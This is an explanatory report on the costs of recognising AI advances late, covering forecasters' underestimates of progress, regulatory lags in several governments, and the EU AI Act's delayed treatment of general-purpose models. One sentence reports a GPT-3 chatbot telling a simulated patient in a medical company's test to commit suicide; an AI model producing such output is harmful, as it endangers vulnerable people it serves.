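# The costs of recognising real AI advances too late

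## What is late recognition of an AI advance, and how can it cost anything?

In May 2020 the AI company OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). GPT-3 continued whatever text a user gave it and could pick up a new task from a few written examples. Most governments turned their attention to such models only after OpenAI released ChatGPT two and a half years later, on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT was a free chatbot that OpenAI made by training a successor to GPT-3, from its GPT-3.5 series, to hold a conversation.

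Late recognition means accepting that an AI capability is real only some time after good public evidence of it existed. For GPT-3 there was a good deal of evidence from the start. The paper that introduced the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), reported that readers had difficulty telling its news articles from human ones. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model got 64.3% right from an instruction alone and 71.2% when the prompt also included worked examples, with no retraining. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), an account of a workshop on GPT-3, records that the specialists there found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more training data. Several expected the trend to continue. Since only some people were late to recognise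 the advance, anyone who says recognition was late has to specify who was late.

The capability also existed before it attracted wide attention. OpenAI (2022) wrote in its launch post that the model underlying ChatGPT had finished training early that year. Much of what changed in November was that anyone could now try such a model for free by typing to it.

### Four dates

Four dates matter for any advance:

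- Demonstration, when someone shows the capability in public.
- Recognition, when an institution first acknowledges it formally, for instance in an official report.
- Response, when a binding rule takes effect or a countermeasure starts to work.
- Arrival, when the harm or the benefit reaches people.

Recognition lag is the time from demonstration to recognition, and response lag is the time from recognition to response. A response comes in time if the two lags add up to no more than the time from demonstration to arrival.

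In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes an "adaptation buffer", the limited time between when the most advanced models can do something and when bad actors can do it with cheap, widely available ones. Toner writes that a capability that first needs a world-class computing cluster often needs only a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. If people took two years to recognise the advance, that whole window could pass before anyone started to respond.

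Economists have long divided delay in much the same way. Milton Friedman, in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), split the total lag in economic policy into the time from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to effect. He noted that accurate forecasting could make the recognition lag negative, although he thought forecasters' record too poor to rely on. He also saw that a late response can do harm. A stimulus that takes effect after the recovery has begun, for example, adds to the swings it was meant to reduce. The lag between action and effect is the reason for specifying above that a countermeasure *works*. A software company may publish a fix within days, but customers aren't protected until they install it.

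None of these dates is exact. Officials may understand a capability long before their institution formally acknowledges it, but formal acknowledgement is the better marker, mainly because outsiders can find and date it. The date of demonstration depends on what companies disclose, since nobody can be late in recognising a capability that a company has kept to itself. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, notes that outsiders know little about systems that developers use only internally.

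### The counterfactual test

Recognising an AI advance late causes a loss only if earlier belief would have led to a different action, and that action would have helped. This is the counterfactual test used in this report. Its first half is a standard result in decision theory. Stanford University's *Value-of-Information* states that information has no value to people who will not change their decision.

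Suppose an agency can spend $10 million on a defence that would completely prevent a $100 million loss. At first the agency estimates a 5% chance of the loss, so the expected loss is $5 million and the defence is not worth buying. Then good evidence of a new AI capability appears, which should raise the estimate to 60%. The expected loss is now $60 million, so an agency that accepts the evidence and buys the defence is $50 million better off on average than one that does not.

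Now suppose that the agency has no legal power to spend the money. The expected loss is as large as before, but disbelief causes none of it, because the agency could not have acted even if it had believed the advance was real. If instead the agency can spend the money but the defence does not work, early belief would have cost $10 million and prevented no harm.

The same decision theory holds that free information cannot make a person worse off, provided they always pick the best action given what they know. Governments often do not, and one that recognises an advance early may still write a bad rule. Showing that late recognition did harm therefore requires evidence both that the government would have acted sooner and that the action would have helped.

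The test also distinguishes harm caused by disbelief from harm with other causes. If a ministry accepted the evidence promptly but had no engineers to act on it, the problem was institutional weakness. If a government understood the technology and decided to leave it alone, that was a political choice, wise or foolish, rather than late recognition. Each apparent case of harmful delay has to pass this test before anyone can estimate the harm. The answer will usually be a matter of degree, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the institution had been convinced sooner. The closest substitutes are what comparable institutions did with the same evidence and what the same institution did once it was convinced.

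### Four kinds of cost

Where a case does pass, the cost takes one or more of four forms:

- Harm that preparation would have reduced. A hospital puts off fixing its software because its managers doubt that AI can find the flaws, and an attacker finds one.
- Benefits forgone. Patients go without a diagnostic tool that works because their doctors assume that it does not.
- Rules written for the wrong technology. The first draft of the European Union's AI Act, from April 2021, had no provisions for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task), and legislators had to add a chapter after ChatGPT.
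- Rushed action later at a higher price. A ministry that ignored AI for years hires an entire testing unit in the month after a scare.

Reducing one of these costs can increase another. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues for giving defenders early access to models that are good at finding software flaws, so that they can fix the flaws and distribute the patches before attackers have the same ability. Defenders who don't believe the models can do this waste the head start. But holding a model back from general release to give them that head start also delays its benefits.

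The benefits lost to late recognition are easy to overcount, because only delay caused by unwarranted doubt should be included. According to Bengio and colleagues, healthcare AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. Some of that time is spent finding out whether the tool is reliable outside the laboratory, and they judged that systems which beat physicians in simulated cases still lacked the consistency that real clinics need.

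Wrongly aimed rules can continue to do harm for years after legislators see the mistake. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) use the history of the internet to argue that early choices about design and governance constrain later ones. On rushed action, Friedman observed that a government cannot increase its spending efficiently overnight, unless success is measured only by the number of people on the payroll.

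### Why doubt can be reasonable

People who doubted AI advances often had decent grounds at the time. Developers choose which demonstrations to publish, and they profit when customers and investors believe them. Much of the evidence comes from scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), an analysis of how the industry measures progress, describes a recurring pattern in which models solve a test's easy items, then its hard ones, leaving the test either obsolete or open to gaming. Companies still put the scores in their press releases.

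Bengio and colleagues give more specific reasons for caution. Many models may have trained on questions that later appear in their tests, and most developers neither track nor disclose this. Pre-release test results also do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, a problem they call the "evaluation gap". In one experiment they cite, experienced programmers believed AI was making them more productive, but it slowed them down by 19% on complex coding tasks. Today's tools are much stronger, but a manager who read that result when it came out had a fair reason to hesitate.

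Readers could find reasons for scepticism in the GPT-3 paper itself. Brown and colleagues reported that the model did poorly on some tests of inference and reading comprehension, and that overlap between test questions and training text might have inflated a few scores. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it likewise warned that the chatbot sometimes wrote plausible-sounding but incorrect answers. Sceptics could also point to the field's history, since funders had cut back AI research in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, after systems fell well short of what researchers had promised.

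A doubt that proved wrong was not necessarily careless. Historians of other hazards have faced the same problem of hindsight. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, when the European Environment Agency commissioned its first set of case studies on ignored warnings, including asbestos and collapsing fisheries, it asked contributors to judge past decisions by the "spirit of the times". The agency's second set, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), attributes delay partly to the novelty of the problems and to institutions that favour the status quo, but also to businesses that manufactured doubt about their own products. The incentives in AI are more mixed. A developer may lose when the public believes that its models are dangerous, but it gains when the public believes that they are capable, so people had some reason to discount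 its claims of capability.

People who take AI's risks very seriously have also misjudged what it could do. Writing of the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) ended in early December 2024. OpenAI then published results for a new model, o3, so Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the reports, added a late note. The model had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. The second edition, in February 2026, listed mathematics problems that need novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. By November, AI systems had proved long-open conjectures, so that entry was out of date.

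Careless and reasonable doubt seem to differ mostly in whether the doubter then names a result that would change their mind, runs a check when one is easy to do, and accepts the advance if that result appears. Some recognition lag is the time that honest checking takes.

### The evidence dilemma

Officials face the same problem as doubters, but with more at stake. Models gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes a long time to collect and assess. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but one that waits for strong evidence may find society unprepared or the harm impossible to mitigate. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the danger of early action more harshly, as entrenching interventions that do not work or even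 do harm.

They also warn policymakers against underestimating capabilities that emerge rapidly and against overreacting to technical advances that may not translate into practical use. Late recognition is a way of making the first mistake. The second leads to premature alarm, which means warning of, or acting on, a capability or harm that does not arrive or arrives much later than expected.

General caution does not protect a government from recognising an advance too late, because AI sometimes improves without warning. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, which models became much better at once users prompted them to work step by step. Researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development drew up scenarios for the same report that range from a halt in progress to AI that matches human remote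 workers by 2030, and the analysis treats all of them as plausible. A government that plans for only one of these scenarios is betting on it, even if it doesn't realise that it is.

The dilemma is milder if officials accept other evidence besides observed harms, because waiting for a new kind of harm to occur guarantees a late response. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers should also use prediction, simulation, adversarial testing and comparisons with past technologies.

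A government can also give different answers for different risks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that equals people at almost all cognitive tasks), rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the possible harm is severe. It sorts risks into those that developers should work on now and those they can defer until more is known about the relevant capabilities, since the worry may turn out to be unfounded. Deferring a risk differs from not believing in it only if someone is watching for the capability and has the authority to act when it appears.

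## How late have forecasters and governments been?

Most people who made careful forecasts about AI in 2025 expected it to improve more slowly than it did. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of results with what several groups had predicted. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best track records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Only AI company leaders tended to expect too much, though not by a lot. Todd's own forecasts were better than most but also underestimated progress.

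A forecast that proves too low makes late recognition more likely, though it isn't itself late recognition, since nobody can accept a result before it exists. An agency that expects a capability in 2030 will plan for 2030, and its staff will have more reason to doubt the first reports of it in 2026.

### What forecasters expected

Much of this record comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in the summer of 2025. Its 339 experts from industry, academia and policy make new forecasts every month (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The organisers chose these experts individually, so they are not a random sample of the field. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*), so the groups can be compared.

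FrontierMath, one of the measures used below, is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Another, the 80% time horizon from the independent evaluator METR, is the length of software task that a model completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
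| LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

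Todd blames two mistakes for the low forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Todd also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the score, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

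The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an open problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million reward. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd writes that AI "seems to have" solved the problem, but that formal validation could take several years. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast progress of this kind in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd had given such progress a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

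According to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, all respondents had published at a leading AI venue. Still, the 28-year gap somewhat exaggerates how wrong they were, because a median doesn't show how likely they thought earlier dates were. A researcher whose even-odds date is 2054 may also have thought there was a 10% chance by 2027.

The wording of a question also affects some of the survey's answers much more than others. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues), which covers the previous round of 2,778 researchers, reported a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047. For machines being able to take over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. AI Impacts does look for such effects, and its *FAQ* describes four differently worded questions about human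 extinction or something similarly bad. These drew similar answers, with a median chance of about 5% in 2023.

The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one researchers had given a year before, but even that correction was too small.

LEAP's experts did better on the mathematics question, although their version was easier to satisfy. In 2025 their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance of this happening by 2030 at 50% or more, while another quarter put it at 10% or less. An official who consulted only one expert could therefore have received very different answers depending on which one they asked.

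Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months happened in six to 18. Progress has also been slower than described in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July 2026, with more data, they put it nearer 75%. At 65%, a step that the scenario places ten months ahead takes about 15 months. But the scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

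### What they got right, and how the questions affect the score

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Anyone who had relied on benchmark scores to predict the effect on jobs would have overestimated it.

One group also predicted the benchmarks well. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest about where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The group forecast 88% for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and the actual score was 80.9%. Its forecast for Cybench, which consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions, was 20 points too low.

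These people were far from typical. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. They forecast the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 almost exactly, while Todd, forecasting some months later, put the score for the end of 2026 at only 32%. Within the group, Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between people who expected such machines by 2030 and those who expected them later, so this comparison does not show that people who expect fast progress forecast better.

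They did worse at predicting effects outside the laboratory. Although they knew the subject well, they underestimated how much customers would pay for AI, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue when the figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

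The ranking of the groups is less certain than the general finding that forecasters underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics from 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. That result combines all the subjects, so superforecasters may still be particularly weak on AI.

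The choice of questions greatly affects any such score. Forecasting surveys rely on benchmarks because they are easy to settle, and benchmarks are where AI has improved fastest. Epoch AI notes that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so five low forecasts may amount to one mistake counted five times. A survey made up mostly of questions about employment, GDP and public opinion would have made the same forecasters look well calibrated, or even slightly prone to overestimating change.

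The score is also skewed towards forecasts that were too low, because Todd was writing in October 2026, when many of the questions still had two months to run. A forecast of $90 billion by December is clearly too low once revenue passes $100 billion in July, but a forecast that is too high can't be marked wrong until the year is over. Todd's own forecast for leading AI companies' revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out to be too high.

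Some questions are also hard to interpret. LEAP asked its panel about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030, and the organisers reported the answers as probabilities. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, pointed out that the question actually asked what share of panellists would later pick each scenario as the best match. Expecting 30% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario is different from thinking it 30% likely. The institute agreed to correct part of its description. Wording cannot explain the FrontierMath or revenue results, because the gaps between forecast and outcome are too large.

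### How long governments took

Forecasters publish numbers, but the evidence on governments is mostly opinion, with little measurement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, from July 2026, reports that foreign policy experts disagreed about almost everything except that governments were failing to keep pace with AI. This finding doesn't show whether governments were slow to see what AI could do or slow to act once they had seen it.

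In 2026, one researcher tried to separate the two, using the same recognition lag and response lag as above. The researcher searched for the first formal recognition of, and the first binding rule on, six milestones in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China, giving 24 combinations. The milestones included ChatGPT, GPT-4, driverless cars and AlphaFold 2 (an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins). The count is exploratory, because one person chose the milestones and decided what qualified as recognition, and there is no agreed method to check the results against.

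Many of the cases had no binding rule in force when the count ended on 31 December 2025. Statisticians call such cases right-censored, meaning the lag is at least as long as the time elapsed but its final length is unknown. Leaving them out would make governments look faster than they were, because only the quick responses would remain. The researcher kept them in, so the United States and United Kingdom have no median lag, because too few of their cases had a binding rule by the cutoff.

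The main finding is that governments often recognise a capability fairly quickly and then take a long time to make binding law. If that's right, disbelief explains less of the delay than people tend to assume. But the count seems to overstate how quickly some capabilities were recognised. It gives the EU negative recognition lags of 19 months for ChatGPT and 23 months for GPT-4, because the first draft of the AI Act came out before either. That draft left out general-purpose AI models, so the EU had noticed AI without recognising the capability that made ChatGPT important.

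Two versions of the median total lag, from demonstration to binding rule, seem to conflict. For China, the median is 10.2 months in the first version and 31 in the second. For the EU, it is between 32.1 and 62.2 months in the first and at least 62 in the second.

The second version merges related milestones. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, 32.1 months after the release of ChatGPT and 62.2 months after the GPT-3 paper. China's rules on "deep synthesis", or AI-generated media, took effect in January 2023, 31 months after the same paper. The longer figures therefore probably count from GPT-3 for all language models, while the shorter ones count separately from each new model. This is an inference from the dates, not the researcher's own account, but it fits all three intervals. China's 10.2 months would then be the median across milestones counted separately.

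On that reading, the longer figures are the better guide to late recognition, because good public evidence existed from 2020. Timing the response to each advance separately can also make one law look like several prompt responses. China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, count as a response to ChatGPT after 8.5 months and to GPT-4 after only 5.0 months. The researcher gives a similar warning about the EU, where the AI Act covered several older capabilities at once, which made the response to the newest ones look faster.

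Even a correctly measured lag does not show how much harm the delay caused. According to the count, there was no binding rule anywhere on the biological risks of tools like AlphaFold 2 by the end of 2025, but that delay would still have to pass the counterfactual test. AI regulation is also not slow by historical standards. The United States did not regulate aviation federally until 1926, 23 years after the first powered flight, but it took only about two years to make a binding rule on driverless cars (China took nine and a half months). The comparison is limited, though, because AI's abilities have been doubling every few months, much faster than aircraft were improving in 1926.

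### The revisions of November 2026

In November 2026 several prominent forecasters brought their dates forward again, mainly because of a report by METR on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration.

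In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, because AI had improved at programming faster than the forecasters expected. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it meant laying off all its human programmers. In August, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported hardly any change.

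Less than three months later, the same group calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They define a "superhuman AI researcher" as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI, and all of them now think it will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given even odds of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

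They reached these dates by several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Extrapolating how much help Anthropic's staff say they get from AI gives mid-2028, and filtering the group's older model to match METR's estimate gives February 2027. The agreement between these dates is limited evidence, because most of the methods depend on data about one company, some of it reported by the company itself. Lifland and colleagues say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion. They could not determine why their earlier model had been so far off.

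Others also brought their forecasts forward. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

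The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks that much of this was late recognition of old evidence rather than a response to new evidence. AI companies had been describing their own acceleration for months, and he says people who changed their minds only when METR confirmed it "should have made a lot of these updates months ago." He has a point, but so did the doubters, because the companies had an interest in the claim and METR was the first outsider to check it from within Anthropic. Waiting a few months for an independent estimate seems reasonable, at least for people who could delay their decisions that long.

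Mowshowitz also thinks some people have now overreacted. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says a plan that works only if the crucial events happen that year is as bad as one that assumes they won't.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation considerably later, giving a median date of 2040 in a debate that Patel published on 27 November. But Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that AI would start improving itself rapidly enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. A government that accepted these more sceptical estimates would still face a one-in-five chance of having only about two years to prepare.

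## What did the gap between GPT-3 and the response to ChatGPT cost?

If the European Union had recognised GPT-3's importance in 2020, its legal duties on general-purpose AI models would probably have applied about six months sooner at most. It is hard to name a serious harm that those months would have prevented. The delay more clearly damaged the law itself. The EU had designed its AI Act around particular uses of AI, and legislators settled the rules for general-purpose models late, after ChatGPT had become famous and while the models' developers lobbied hard.

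### What people made of GPT-3

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020 and began giving selected developers access in June. Within weeks, some had shown the model writing simple working apps from plain-English descriptions, although OpenAI had trained it only to continue text.

Many specialists were unimpressed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the hype "way too much" that July, because the model still made silly mistakes. In August Gary Marcus and computer scientist Ernest Davis published a collection of its failures in MIT Technology Review. They gave GPT-3 a story about someone who adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the drinker died. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, compared trying to build intelligent machines by scaling up language models to trying to reach the moon by building high-altitude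 aeroplanes.

GPT-3's critics were right about its weaknesses. But a government had reason to act even if it doubted that GPT-3 was intelligent or ever would be, because the model wrote fluent text on any subject for anyone with access. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors made this point in their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", arguing that language models string words together without understanding them, and that this was part of the danger because readers would take the output for something a person had meant.

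Others had started to document harms. By May 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, had listed several in a briefing for EU legislators, *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). General-purpose systems had produced extremist content, shown bias against Muslims and revealed personal data. The briefing also describes a GPT-3 chatbot that told a person to commit suicide, but the person was a made-up patient in a test by the medical company Nabla.

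The warnings were easy to discount for two reasons. First, OpenAI had held back GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, as too dangerous in 2019 and then released it without obvious disaster. Second, few people could test GPT-3 themselves. OpenAI kept a waiting list until November 2021, and for those first 18 months most officials knew the model only from other people's accounts. Marcus and Davis said OpenAI had not given them access, so they had to run their tests through a colleague.

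### What governments had planned for

Official policy in these years mostly treated AI as a set of separate applications. The European Commission's White Paper on AI, published in February 2020, three months before GPT-3, proposed to judge an application's risk by its sector and intended use. The British government's National AI Strategy said in September 2021 that the government took the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence seriously. But in July 2022 the government also proposed to regulate AI according to its use and its effects in a particular setting.

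China came closest to an exception. Its draft rules on deep synthesis, from January 2022, covered software that writes text or answers questions as well as deepfake video. Regulators issued the final version on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared. They seem to have been thinking mainly of deepfakes, so the rules are weak evidence that they had recognised what GPT-3 could do. But the rules show that a government could regulate text generators with binding law before ChatGPT.

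In the United States the problem was mostly a lack of attention. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had visited Washington for years to teach legislators about AI, but his audience was almost always just a few congressional aides. According to a December 2023 article in the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, the same talks were packed after ChatGPT went viral.

### Why a law about uses has trouble with a general-purpose model

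The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, almost 11 months after the GPT-3 paper. It would have banned a few uses of AI and set strict requirements for a list of "high-risk" ones, such as hiring and school admissions. Chatbot providers would have had to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine, and there would have been no new requirements for most other AI.

The classification depended on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider has in mind. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces this idea to product safety law, where it works well because a manufacturer knows whether it is making a toy or a pacemaker. OpenAI could not have specified GPT-3's purpose in that way.

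Suppose a small company in Lyon builds a tool for screening job applicants on top of GPT-3. Hiring is on the high-risk list, so the company has to show that its system is accurate, robust and trained on suitable data. But OpenAI trained the model, and the Lyon company can't inspect the training data or retrain the model from scratch. OpenAI could supply what is missing but has no duty to, because GPT-3 itself has no high-risk purpose. If the model is biased, hundreds of other companies have built the same bias into their products, and each has to find it separately.

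The high-risk list also missed people who used a model directly. *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021) gave the example of a digital assistant that offers financial, legal or medical advice, which did not appear to fall into any of the high-risk categories. The Commission could not easily have added it later, because the draft allowed additions only within the eight areas it already named.

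There is still a good argument for regulating uses. The same model poses very different risks when it helps with a poem and when it helps to reject a job applicant, and a rule that applies to the model burdens both uses. Microsoft made this argument to the Commission in March 2023, and OpenAI had made it before releasing ChatGPT. The final Act regulates uses and models separately.

### From exemption to enforcement

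The Commission received 304 responses to its proposal before the consultation closed on 6 August 2021, according to the legal news service JD Supra. At least two named GPT-3. In *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, submitted that month, the Future of Life Institute predicted that future systems would be even more general than GPT-3, and asked for risk assessments to cover foreseeable misuse as well as a system's stated purpose. Clarke and colleagues, most of them at the University of Cambridge, urged the Commission to work out how to regulate the riskiest uses of general-purpose systems before those systems had a stronger hold on the market.

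In the EU, the Commission drafts a law, and then the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each settle their own version before negotiating a common one. Slovenia was chairing the Council in late 2021. The Council of the EU's progress report of 22 November, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), described a new section of the law for AI that "can be used for many different purposes". The text that came out a week later exempted such systems. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the explanation that accompanied the new article. Selling or using a general-purpose system would not in itself trigger any of the law's requirements, and whoever gave the system a specific purpose would be responsible for it.

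By this report's measures, the EU recognised general-purpose AI in November 2021, about 18 months after the GPT-3 paper and a year before ChatGPT. Its response began with a decision not to regulate these systems, and binding duties took another 44 months. The response lag was more than twice as long as the recognition lag.

France took over the Council's chair in January 2022 and reversed that decision. Its proposal of 13 May deleted the exemption and applied some of the high-risk requirements to providers of general-purpose systems that others might use for high-risk purposes. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reproduces the main passage. The Future of Life Institute wanted further requirements, including an outside assessment of every general-purpose system before its release. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, reported opponents' complaint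 that the French definition would capture many systems that nobody intended for high-risk uses. The definition did include simple image and speech recognition.

Pressure for stronger rules kept growing in the autumn of 2022. In October, ten civil society organisations asked for duties on providers. On 24 November, six days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Firefox maker Mozilla (2022) argued in a briefing that the Act could not be "future-proof" unless it dealt specifically with general-purpose AI.

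The EU Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT launched. Earlier drafts already had provisions on general-purpose AI, so these were not a reaction to ChatGPT. They were also unfinished, since the governments left the Commission to adapt the detailed obligations later, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. Providers could also avoid these obligations by ruling out all high-risk uses in good faith.

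Parliament had been debating the subject since the summer of 2022, and ChatGPT made the debate much more urgent. In March 2023 the two members leading its work proposed to classify AI that writes complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would cover many activities that were not risky at all. Parliament dropped the idea from the version it adopted on 14 June and instead created a category of "foundation models". Providers of these models would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, register their models and, if the models generated content, publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

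During the final negotiations that autumn, France, Germany and Italy opposed strict rules for these models because they feared hurting European start-ups. France had high hopes for a French one, Mistral AI. The negotiators reached agreement on 8 December 2023 after what Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call an unprecedented 36-hour marathon.

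The final Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them, give companies that build on them the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers have only the last two duties. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk", must also evaluate the models, test them with simulated attacks, protect them against theft and intrusion, and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance.

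### Was the EU caught out?

When the Commission presented its draft law, Margrethe Vestager, who led its digital policy, called the approach "future-proof", although the draft did not mention the kind of AI that would power ChatGPT. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was advising the Commission, had sent back 20 pages of comments on an earlier version. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, later said that ChatGPT had revealed a "blind spot". Many critics hold that events simply overtook the EU, but Boine and Rolnick explain the mistake as path dependence. The Commission had chosen its approach in the White Paper before GPT-3 existed, and kept to it in 2021 although the evidence had changed. In their view, general-purpose AI did not fit into a law built around end uses.

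The critics add that the delay helped the companies, which by 2023 had a famous and valuable product to defend. *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 277 meetings on AI that members of Parliament reported in 2023 up to mid-October. Two-thirds were with companies and trade associations, up from 56% in 2019–2022. The busiest month was March, when the lead members proposed strict rules for general-purpose AI. By June Parliament had retreated to a milder version. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its preferred wording for dozens of provisions. Legislators would have faced less lobbying if they had settled the matter in 2021.

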